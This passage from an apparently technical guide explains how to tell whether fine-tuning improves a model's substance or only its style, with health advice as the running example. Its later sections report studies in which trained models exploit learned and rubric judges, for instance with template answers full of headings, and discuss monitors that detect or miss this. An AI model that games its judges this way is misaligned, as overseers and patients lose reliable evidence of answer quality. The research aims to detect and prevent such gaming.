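Style can still matter to the patient. Two answers may contain the same warning, one in the first sentence and the other after 300 words about doses. A patient who gets the second answer and stops reading halfway may take both drugs. The evaluator should ask separately whether the content changed and whether readers are better off. To test the second, laypeople could each read one version and say what they would do. If 85 of 100 would avoid ibuprofen after reading the reordered answer, but only 60 of 100 after reading the original (invented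 numbers), the new order is a real improvement, even though fine-tuning added no medical knowledge.

Expressed confidence is harder to classify as style or substance. "This combination is dangerous" and "this combination may cause problems" make different claims about the risk, so replacing one with the other changes more than style. But an evaluator can check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Answers given with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base model's probabilities for its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that fine-tuning made the match considerably worse.

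### Win rates at equal length

The simplest adjustment starts with the win rate, the share of questions on which graders prefer the tuned model's answer to the starting model's. In an invented example, graders prefer the tuned model's answer on 65% of 1,000 questions. The tuned model usually gives longer answers, so the evaluator sorts the pairs of answers by length.

| Length of the tuned model's answer | Pairs | Tuned model preferred |
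|---|---|---|
| About three times the other's | 600 | 450 (75%) |
| About the same | 300 | 162 (54%) |
| About half the other's | 100 | 38 (38%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 650 (65%) |

When the answers are equally long, the tuned model wins only 54% of the time. A regression reaches the same figure using all the pairs. It extends the Bradley-Terry formula with a term for length:

P(tuned model preferred) = σ(β + γz), where z = (tuned length − starting length) / (tuned length + starting length).

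The three groups have z values of 0.5, 0 and −0.33. With β = 0.16 and γ = 1.88, the formula gives 75%, 54% and 39%, close to the observed rates. Setting z to zero removes the length term and leaves σ(0.16), or 54%. This adjustment removes 11 of the 15 points by which the raw win rate exceeded 50%.

The remaining 4 points may be chance. With only 300 pairs of equal length, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 60%. The regression can narrow the interval by using all 1,000 pairs, but its result depends on the relationship it assumes between length and preference.

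Adjusting for length can also hide real improvements. If the tuned model's answers are longer because they include warnings that the starting model left out, graders have a good reason to prefer them, but the regression will attribute that preference to length. A low adjusted win rate therefore doesn't prove that the content stayed the same. The tuned model may also sound warmer or more certain, which could raise the adjusted win rate without any improvement in content.

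Automatic benchmarks often correct for answer length. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to his book on RLHF, Nathan Lambert explains that AlpacaEval and WildBench, which use language models to grade chat answers, both do this because so many tuned models had become long-winded.

### Rewarding length alone

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the apparent gain from a learned judge they could reproduce without one. They used 7-billion-parameter models already trained to imitate good answers, and three sets of preference data. WebGPT has general questions with human ratings, Stack has technical questions with user votes, and RLCD has conversations with automatically generated preferences.

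"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" first fine-tuned models against ordinary learned judges with PPO. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To see how much of the rise in judge score came from length, the study grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and measured the rise within each group. On WebGPT, answers of similar length scored almost no higher after fine-tuning than before.

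Then they replaced the judge with a reward for length alone:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

An answer of exactly the target length earned 1 point, regardless of its content. The target was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For comparison, the researchers also drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
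| Share of the judge-score gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model after training with a learned judge | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length reward did about as well as the learned judges on all three tasks. Language models imitating human raters compared the models on 500 questions per task, so differences of 1 or 2 points could easily be due to chance. A win rate of 58% in this setting is therefore poor evidence that the model learned anything about good answers from a judge.

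Two training runs can reach the same win rate in different ways, so equal win rates don't show that the judges taught only length. Length alone also did not determine the win rate. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains this. Repetition and other padding would have moved the model far from its starting point, so the penalty may have favored adding description instead. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

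The ratings may have contained little for a judge to learn besides a preference for longer answers. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that raters no longer favoured longer answers overall, the judge's accuracy on held-out pairs dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance.

In an older study, length explained only part of the gain. Stiennon and colleagues, whose 2020 work on summaries was Cotra's precedent, also found that their tuned models wrote more. Correcting for length lowered the models' win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, but raters still preferred the largest tuned model's summaries about 65% of the time. The raters could check each summary against the original post, which probably made them harder to impress with polish than patients would be.

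### Regression on several style features

Length is only one way to please a grader. The best-known correction for several features at once comes from Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena. Visitors to this website put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style features to the Bradley-Terry model that turns the votes into a ranking:

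P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Each β is a model's strength after the correction. The z terms compare the two answers' length and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each z is the difference between the two values divided by their sum, as in the worked example, so an extra 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (z = 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (z = 0.02). The γ coefficients measure how much each feature influences voters.

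Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. An evaluator with only two models can use the same formula and report the tuned model's β minus the starting model's β.

In 2025, Arena added emojis and tone to the style features it controls for, using a language model to classify tone on a five-step scale. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the model to mock them. Training a health model on such votes could reward cheerfulness even where a calm statement of the risk would serve the patient better.

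Arena still maintains a style-controlled text ranking. In 2026, andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that a model was missing from the published data, and a staff member updated the data. Arena has also added terms to the regression, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, so it added a term for each bias. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that corrects for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

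None of these terms measures whether an answer is true. In July 2026 Arena introduced a separate ranking that combines votes with fact-checking and gives factuality a default weight of 25%. It uses more than 2 million labelled claims from about 170,000 comparisons. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, users have to switch this ranking on, and a claim counts as factual if credible online sources support it. This fact-checking would catch the statement that ibuprofen is safe with lithium, but it could miss an answer that leaves out the warning.

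### The Llama 4 episode

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how much a developer could gain by tuning for these votes. Meta advertised second place on LMArena for its Maverick model, but the ranked model was an experimental version optimised for conversation, which wrote long, enthusiastic answers with many emojis. The version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it. In LMArena's analysis, the experimental version also lost places once the regression controlled for tone and emojis.

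The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the gap between second and 32nd place doesn't measure the effect of style alone. Choosing the version with the highest score may also have widened the gap. According to a study described in the news round-up *Alibaba outdoes itself with latest open models*, Meta privately tested 27 versions before the release and published only the best one's score. Chatbot Arena disputed the study's claims. If 27 equally good versions each receive a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. The chosen version therefore needs a final test on new questions.

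Willison quotes a reply from Meta's side that such benchmarks are often skewed towards uses that differ from ordinary people's. That is a reason to test a health model on patients' questions, but it doesn't justify advertising one model with another's score.

### Rewriting both models' answers

Regression uses whatever differences in style happen to occur, and these may go together with differences in quality. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. They acknowledge that their method can't separate such effects, and they hope to run randomised trials. Rewriting comes closer to an experiment because the evaluator sets the style directly:

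1. An editor, or a third language model, lists every claim and recommendation in each answer, together with the confidence expressed.
2. The editor writes these up in a fixed format, for example plain paragraphs with no greeting, headings or emojis, with the points in a standard order.
3. A second person compares each rewrite with the original and restores anything that the editor added, dropped or corrected.
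4. Physicians grade the originals and the rewrites without knowing which model wrote them. No physician sees both versions of the same answer.

In the invented example from the start, physicians accepted 50 of the base model's 100 answers and 70 of the tuned model's. Suppose they accept 52 and 68 after rewriting. The gain shrinks from 20 answers to 16, so presentation accounted for about 4 of those 20. With only 100 questions, such a small change could be chance, and measuring it would take several times as many.

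The third step matters because a capable editor may correct the answers while rewriting them. A language model that knows about lithium and ibuprofen might add the missing warning to the base model's answer, which would make the tuned model's advantage look like style. The evaluator can check for this by planting errors in some answers and counting how many remain after the rewriting.

If the tuned model makes twelve useful points and a strict word limit leaves room for six, the rewrite removes content that the test should measure. It is better to keep all the claims and let the lengths differ where the content does. Putting the points in a standard order can also hide an improvement. If the tuned model's main improvement is to put the warning first, a standard order gives both models that benefit, so only a test with lay readers will detect it.

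In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested what language-model judges respond to by rewriting answers from a tuned model based on Llama 3 8B. They had GPT-4o-mini change the style of the answers and instructed it not to change or remove any factual claim. For another version, the researchers themselves changed one important fact in each answer, for example from "always" to "never". They measured how far the model's score fell on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4.

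| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge therefore penalized a sarcastic but correct answer far more than a polite answer with a serious error. It also rated each model's style, correctness and other qualities separately, and its style ratings predicted the overall score almost perfectly. The researchers did not check the automatic rewrites for lost information, so shortening the answers may have removed some useful content. The judges also dated from 2024, and the audits of judges showed that newer ones detect a planted error much more reliably. But the experiment is a good reason to have physicians rather than another language model grade the rewritten answers.

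### How few tokens training changes

Another approach is to look for style in individual tokens. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a fine-tuned model, Llama 2 7B Chat, answer 1,000 questions. For each token in its answers, they gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, and recorded how highly the base model ranked that token.

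The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2%. The exceptions were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or parts of refusals and safety warnings. Words with factual content usually matched the base model's first choice. The two models agreed more as an answer went on.

Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a style and that the knowledge comes from the base model. To test this, they wrote URIAL, a prompt with general instructions and three example answers in the style of a chat assistant. On their own test questions, base models with this prompt matched or beat some fine-tuned versions.

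The result was weaker on another benchmark, MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 marks answers out of 10. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3 70B scored 6.40 with the URIAL prompt and 8.74 after its developer's fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored 6.50 and 8.99. Much of GPT-4's gap came from follow-up questions, on which the base model scored 5.04 and the tuned model 9.03. URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions, and adding some raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on them from 5.31 to 6.44. The comparison therefore understates what a better prompt could achieve, but it shows that copying an assistant's style from three examples doesn't reproduce everything fine-tuning does.

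The token counts also have a more basic limitation. At every step, the base model is given the tuned model's answer so far, including all the good choices already made in it. Once an answer begins "No, ibuprofen can raise the level of", the base model may well rank "lithium" as the most likely next token. If it had generated the whole answer itself, it might have started with "Yes", and the rest of the answer would then have supported that. The difference in that one opening token determines whether the patient gets the warning.

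A few rare tokens can also make a particular answer almost unreachable. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% of the tokens is about 16. If the base model gives each of those a probability of 5%, the chance that it writes all 16 is 0.05^16, or about 1 in 6.6 × 10^20. A good answer is easier to write than this suggests, since many other wordings would do, but the calculation shows why two models can agree on most tokens and still write very different answers.

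In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026) tested this directly on competition maths by comparing the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model wrote the solutions, but wherever the two models' token probabilities differed strongly, the next token came from the tuned model. Replacing an average of 38 tokens per solution, or about 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the tuned model's level. In the reverse experiment, putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the tuned model's solutions lowered accuracy to about 8%. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable to a human reader.

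The experiment shows that a few ordinary-looking words can account for the whole gain, so an evaluator should judge complete answers and use token counts only to find where the two models differ. Because this training used verifiable rewards, the experiment doesn't show that training against a learned judge changes equally useful tokens.

### Checked answers before and after tuning

Questions with known answers avoid most problems with style because a program compares the final answer with the correct one, so a friendly tone doesn't raise the score. Format can still matter, since a base model may give the correct answer but bury it in a long text or follow it with another question. Suppose it gets 70 of 100 questions right but the program can't find 15 of those answers, so its measured score is 55. A tuned model that gets the same 70 right and states its answers clearly will appear to gain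 15 points. The evaluator should give both models examples of the required format and read a sample of the answers marked wrong.

Several older studies used tests of this kind, all on models that developers have long since replaced. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters against a learned judge. The small models then did worse on standard language tests. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better than before when the prompt contained only the question, and about as well as before when it also contained examples. Fine-tuning therefore made examples less necessary for these two models.

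In OpenAI's GPT-4 report, fine-tuning barely changed average scores on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the fine-tuned model 74.0%. These exams measure knowledge well, but they can't show whether a model uses that knowledge when a patient asks an ordinary question.

In 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a fine-tuned GPT-3, and wrote that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. Its main argument was that fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, which makes new knowledge less likely but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI's separate results for the two stages, training on human examples and then against the judge, are more informative. On TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 22% of the time, compared with 21% after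 the first stage and 41% after the second. But on tasks where the model should have used only the text it was given, the share of answers with made-up information fell from 41% to 8% in the first stage and then rose to 17% in the second. The judge-based stage therefore changed the content of answers, improving one measure and worsening the other, and a comparison of GPT-3 with the finished InstructGPT would have hidden the decline.

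Feuer and colleagues also separated the stages. They took three models based on Llama 3 8B that had already learned from example answers, and trained each further on about 60,000 preference pairs, without a separate judge. The models' scores from a language-model judge rose by 8.1, 22.8 and 4.6 points, even though their scores on tests of world knowledge fell by 1.0, 1.8 and 1.8 points. Results for following instructions and for safety were mixed, and mostly changed little.

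### Results from open training recipes

Tülu 3 allows a more detailed comparison because the Allen Institute for AI, which released it in late 2024, published the model from each training stage. In the first stage, the model learned from example answers. In the second, the judge-based stage, it learned directly from pairs of answers, many of which GPT-4o had rated, although the judge supplied labels instead of scoring answers during training. The third stage used verifiable rewards. The table gives the institute's results for the 8-billion-parameter version.

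| Test | After example answers | After judged pairs | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (language-model judge, adjusted for length) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |

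Training on the judged pairs raised the MATH score by 10.5 points, far more than the later training on verifiable rewards did. A program checked the MATH answers, so the gain can't come from answers that only look better. Part of it may come from writing out more steps, but in maths that can be what makes the answer right. Recall of facts didn't change, and safety got worse. AlpacaEval 2, the judge's own measure, rose most. The institute used these tests while developing the recipe, so the gains may be somewhat larger than they would be on new tests.

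These results contradict those of Feuer and colleagues, who started from the same family of base models and saw knowledge decline. Tülu 3 used several times as many pairs, included the model's own answers, and aimed some of the data at particular skills. Nobody has isolated which of these differences mattered. Whether content improves or declines evidently depends on the training recipe, so an evaluator can't infer it from the name of the method.

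OLMo 3, the institute's 2025 model family, went through similar stages, but its results are less informative about judges because many of its preference pairs treat a strong model's answer as better than a much weaker model's without a judge comparing them. Lambert adds that its developers chose a final version with higher maths, coding and reasoning scores over versions that did best on chat benchmarks with a language-model judge. The version a judge scores highest can therefore differ from the one that gets the most answers right, even within the same training run.

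Rubric rewards offer evidence closer to health advice. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using a language model to check each answer against a rubric specific to that question. Scores were up to 31% higher on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, than with training against a judge that gave one overall mark. These gains are relative, so for a model that gets a third of the GPQA questions right, 7% is little more than 2 percentage points.

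The gain on HealthBench is larger but less independent of the training, because a model trained on rubrics may do well there partly by having learned to write answers that cover many criteria. GPQA questions have fixed answers, so the small gain there is better evidence that the model improved in substance.

### Lambert's case for style

Lambert, who led the work on Tülu 3, thinks the phrase "just style" has held back people's understanding of RLHF. He argues that style is part of what makes information valuable. New books that retell familiar material can become bestsellers, and a model that people enjoy using provides something of value. He also argues that RLHF, when developers do it well, also improves results on widely used tests.

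Lambert illustrates the change with two answers that the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 gave when asked what RLHF is. The version trained only on examples writes four paragraphs. After preference training, the model gives similar information at greater length, with numbered points, bold headings, and lists of applications and challenges. Lambert doesn't claim that all such changes are improvements. He describes developers who pushed "chattiness" too far and published misleading scores, and he quotes a note from Alibaba's Qwen developers that preference training improved human ratings but lowered benchmark results.

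The evidence supports his second argument for some recipes. Training on the judged pairs in Tülu 3 raised maths scores by more than a change in tone could. But the same stage did not change factual recall, and preference training reduced it in experiments by Feuer and colleagues. For a clinic, the maths gain is a weak reason to expect better drug advice, since answering the lithium question depends more on recalling an interaction than on working through several steps.

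His first argument is about value, so tests of knowledge can't refute it. Whether it applies to health advice depends on what the style does for the reader. Numbered points that help a patient notice the warning have value even if fine-tuning added no knowledge about lithium. Warmth that makes a patient trust a wrong answer does harm, though the patient might rate that answer highly. Arena votes, AlpacaEval scores and length-adjusted win rates all measure which answer a grader prefers, so they can't distinguish helpful style from harmful style. A clinic can distinguish the two by having physicians grade the rewritten answers for content and asking lay readers of the originals what they would do next.

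## Testing whether the model is exploiting the judge

Rewriting answers in the same style shows how much of a gain came from presentation, but judges also make mistakes about content. If a judge gives credit for the lithium warning whenever an answer mentions "possible interactions", the tuned model can learn to write that phrase and leave out the warning. To detect this, an evaluator has to compare the judge score with a gold measure throughout training.

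### The two-judge test

This test extends the periodic gold measurement that helps a developer decide when to stop training. Each saved version of the model answers the same questions, and both the training judge and a gold judge score every answer. The gold judge is usually a stronger language model, because physicians rarely have time to grade every version. The questions should differ from the training questions, because a model can learn phrases that satisfy the training rubrics without getting better at answering other questions.

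The size of the gap between the two scores means little. Suppose one judge is always 20 points more generous than the other. It might give three successive versions 50, 60 and 65 points, while the stricter judge gives them 30, 40 and 45. The gap is large, but both judges have the model improving by 10 points and then by 5. In general, if a judge's average score at step t is

J(t) = Q(t) + b,

where Q(t) is the quality of the answers and b is a fixed bias, the change between two steps is Q(t₂) − Q(t₁), and b cancels out. A fixed bias therefore shifts a curve up or down but cannot bend it. If the stricter judge had given 30, 40 and 36 points, no fixed bias in either judge could explain why its score fell while the other judge's rose.

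This argument doesn't cover a bias that depends on the answers. If the gold judge takes off 5 points for every extra 100 words, the score will fall by 20 points as answers grow from 200 to 600 words, even if the advice is just as good. The gold score can also fall because the model has specialised too narrowly in the training questions. A second test set that resembles those questions helps to detect this, since narrow specialisation should do little harm there. A falling gold score is therefore a strong reason to examine the answers, but it doesn't prove exploitation by itself.

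### Two training runs that peaked early

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ran this test on Qwen3-8B, which they trained with rubrics on medical questions in one run and science questions in another. The medical training rubrics had about 30 criteria each. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, was the gold judge. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the model's answers to new questions: 1,000 from the hard part of HealthBench for the medical run, and 368 from the ResearchQA benchmark for the science run.

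In the medical run, the gold score and the training judge's score both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%. Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with judges that give a single overall score.

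Yang and colleagues also checked whether a changing bias in Claude could explain the decline. At step 600 of the medical run, GPT-4o-mini accepted 88% of the criteria and Claude only 49%. GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected 41.5% of the criteria, while the reverse happened for only 2.5%. The late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Such a template can satisfy a criterion like "well-organized" on every question, whatever the answer contains. Exploitation is therefore a more likely explanation than a growing bias in Claude.

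Late in the science run, every answer reached the maximum length, so some of the decline may come from answers that were cut off. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) reports a large effect of this kind in legal reasoning. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 50% to 7%, but the share of answers that gave a verdict in the required form also fell, from 90% to 11%, because the answers had grown to fill the 256 tokens available and left no room for the verdict. The reward was a hand-written formula that counted citations, legal terms and words, so the experiment is not evidence about learned judges. An evaluator should report the share of finished answers separately, since a model that runs out of space may need a different remedy from one that has learned to give bad advice.

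### Dropping criteria at random

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues ignore a random selection of each rubric's criteria at every training step. Within a step, they score all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares those answers with one another. The selection is different the next time the question comes up. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

This doesn't change which answers training favours on average. Suppose an answer is ahead of its group's average by δₖ on criterion k, which has weight wₖ. If the program drops each criterion with probability f, the answer's total lead has

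mean (1 − f) Σ wₖδₖ and variance f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ².

The factor 1 − f is the same for every answer, so GRPO's scaling removes it. Dropout adds noise, and it adds the most to answers whose lead depends on one criterion. For example, one answer might lead by 4 points on a single criterion and another by 1 point on each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first answer and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation of their results.

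The table gives the gold scores.

| Training | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16 points from its peak. Training with the full rubric and keeping the version from the peak would have beaten the typical late-training result with dropout by about 1 point in medicine and 10 in science. Developers who use dropout therefore still need gold measurements during the run, though the score falls less if they stop late.

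The medical gains may also be chance, because almost every result comes from a single training run. The researchers repeated one dropout condition, the medical run of a 4-billion-parameter model with half the criteria dropped. The model scored 26.2% the first time and 23.1% the second, compared with 23.2% when trained with the full rubric. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, but it too comes from one run.

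Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement. If ordinary dropout drops each of two such versions independently with probability 50%, it removes both only 25% of the time. Block Dropout, a variant that drops similar criteria together, removes both 50% of the time. It scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons. The 2.8-point difference comes from the condition with repeated runs, and averaging those runs reduces it to less than 1 point.

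Two other changes made the medical results worse than training with the full rubric. Dropping about 60% of the criteria lowered the late gold score to 27.7%, probably because too little of the rubric remained. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the model's answers lowered it to 27.0%. Those may be the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

### A judge that misapplies the rubric

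Yang's two judges used the same rubrics for the test questions, so comparing the judges could show that one had misapplied a rubric, but not that a rubric left out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested for these two problems separately.

To study errors by the judge, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the training judge's verdicts. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept, and calculated

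exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly accepted criteria.

If the training judge newly accepts criteria worth 200 points and all three panel members reject 80 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it. But a judge that makes random mistakes will newly accept some criteria wrongly even if the model has learned nothing about them. The rise with the weak judge is therefore better evidence of exploitation than the roughly steady rate with the strong one.

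HealthBench scores were consistent with this. The model trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and then fell to 27.7%, while the one trained against gpt-oss-120b reached about 32% and stayed there. When the researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tuned models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate rose by about as much as before.

The judges' 53,447 errors fell into three groups of similar size, which the lithium question can illustrate:

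- The judge accepts part of a criterion as the whole. The criterion asks for a warning about lithium levels and advice to call the prescriber, but the answer only recommends calling the prescriber.
- It credits something the answer never states. The answer suggests paracetamol, and the judge infers that it must have warned against ibuprofen.
- It accepts something related but less precise, such as a remark that many painkillers interact with other medicines.

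GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions. An evaluator can therefore write test pairs for each group of errors before training and use them to audit any rubric judge. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones should also remove some opportunities for the first error.

The panel is also an imperfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with about 3,200 labels from medical experts, using a measure that gives equal weight to accepted and rejected criteria. Of the two training judges, GPT-4o-mini scored 76 out of 100 and gpt-oss-120b scored 80, while the panel members scored 80 or 81. The training judges differed by only 4 points, yet training against them had very different outcomes. Since gpt-oss-120b agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, the panel's verdict doesn't show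 which is right when the two disagree.

### A rubric that leaves things out

For the second problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained against gpt-oss-120b with those from the starting model. The three panel members preferred the tuned model on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without them.

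They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities, without a rubric. The tuned model's answers scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, but lower on factual correctness (by 0.85 points), relevance (1.10) and conciseness (2.91). The score on HealthBench, which is itself a set of rubrics, had improved during the same run.

This may be because about 90% of the weight in the training rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depended on the absence of errors or unwanted content. After training, answers met 43% of the first type of criteria, up from 28%, and 50% of the second type, down from 52%. Answers also became 2.8 times as long and contained more incorrect claims.

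Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong. A rubric for a question about lithium and painkillers may award points for the warning, a safer painkiller, the symptoms of lithium poisoning and advice on when to seek help. An answer can earn every point and still recommend a dangerous lithium dose. Farrow, Li and colleagues showed that such an error can leave a rubric score unchanged. Training against a rubric also encourages the longer answers in which such errors can occur.

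However, the judges without a rubric may have been biased towards the starting model, because they were told to penalise padding and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Physicians did not check which of the two verdicts was right. The apparent loss of factual correctness is the most important result to confirm, and physicians could do this by counting the false claims in a sample of both models' answers. If they confirm it, the developer can add penalties for false or irrelevant claims, which Mahmoud and colleagues propose but did not test.

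### Biases that researchers planted

In ordinary training, nobody has a complete list of the judge's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a judge and recorded when the model began to exploit it. The reward in training was

judge score + 0.5 × b,

where b was 1 if the answer contained a chosen feature and 0 if it did not. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each of these biases on two sets of tasks, HealthBench questions and general instructions.

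The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. Exploitation began anywhere from step 68, for blessings on HealthBench, to step 478, for self-praise on general instructions. It tended to begin sooner when the feature had appeared about as often in good answers as in bad ones early in training. Self-praise was initially more common in bad answers, so training for quality discouraged it at first. A judge that seems safe in a trial run of 300 steps may therefore still have a weakness that the model will exploit in a longer run.

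Training without a planted bias shows what the exploits cost:

| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Trained without a planted bias | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Trained with a bias for particular words | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Trained with a bias for blessings | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| Trained with a bias for self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 |

With the biases for words and blessings, both HealthBench scores rose slightly during training but ended 3 to 4 points below the score after training without the bias. Exploitation can therefore remove most of a possible gain without lowering the gold score below its starting value, so comparing only with the model before training can hide the harm. The Arena-Hard scores barely changed in either case, so a general chat benchmark may not reveal damage to health advice.

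Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that searches training logs for exploitation. It compares early and late answers, looks for a feature that has become more common, and narrows down when the change began. It had no information about the planted bias and no access to scores with that bias removed. In all six runs, its estimate was within 6 steps of the period that the researchers had identified. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the exploitation in three of the six. But all six runs had one strong bias and actual exploitation, so this comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm or how well it would handle several weak biases at once.

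### When the gold judge's score rises too

The two-judge test can also fail to detect exploitation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge to score each answer from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, some immediately and others after reasoning. They then trained three small chat models against these judges.

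The table lists four of the judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's score for the tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rises to a high level |
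| 8 billion, reasoning learned without the gold judge's example | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rises to a high level |

Agreement did not predict the outcome. The top two judges in the table were almost equally accurate, but training against them had opposite results, and the same is true of the bottom two. Among judges that didn't reason, larger ones delayed the decline but did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either.

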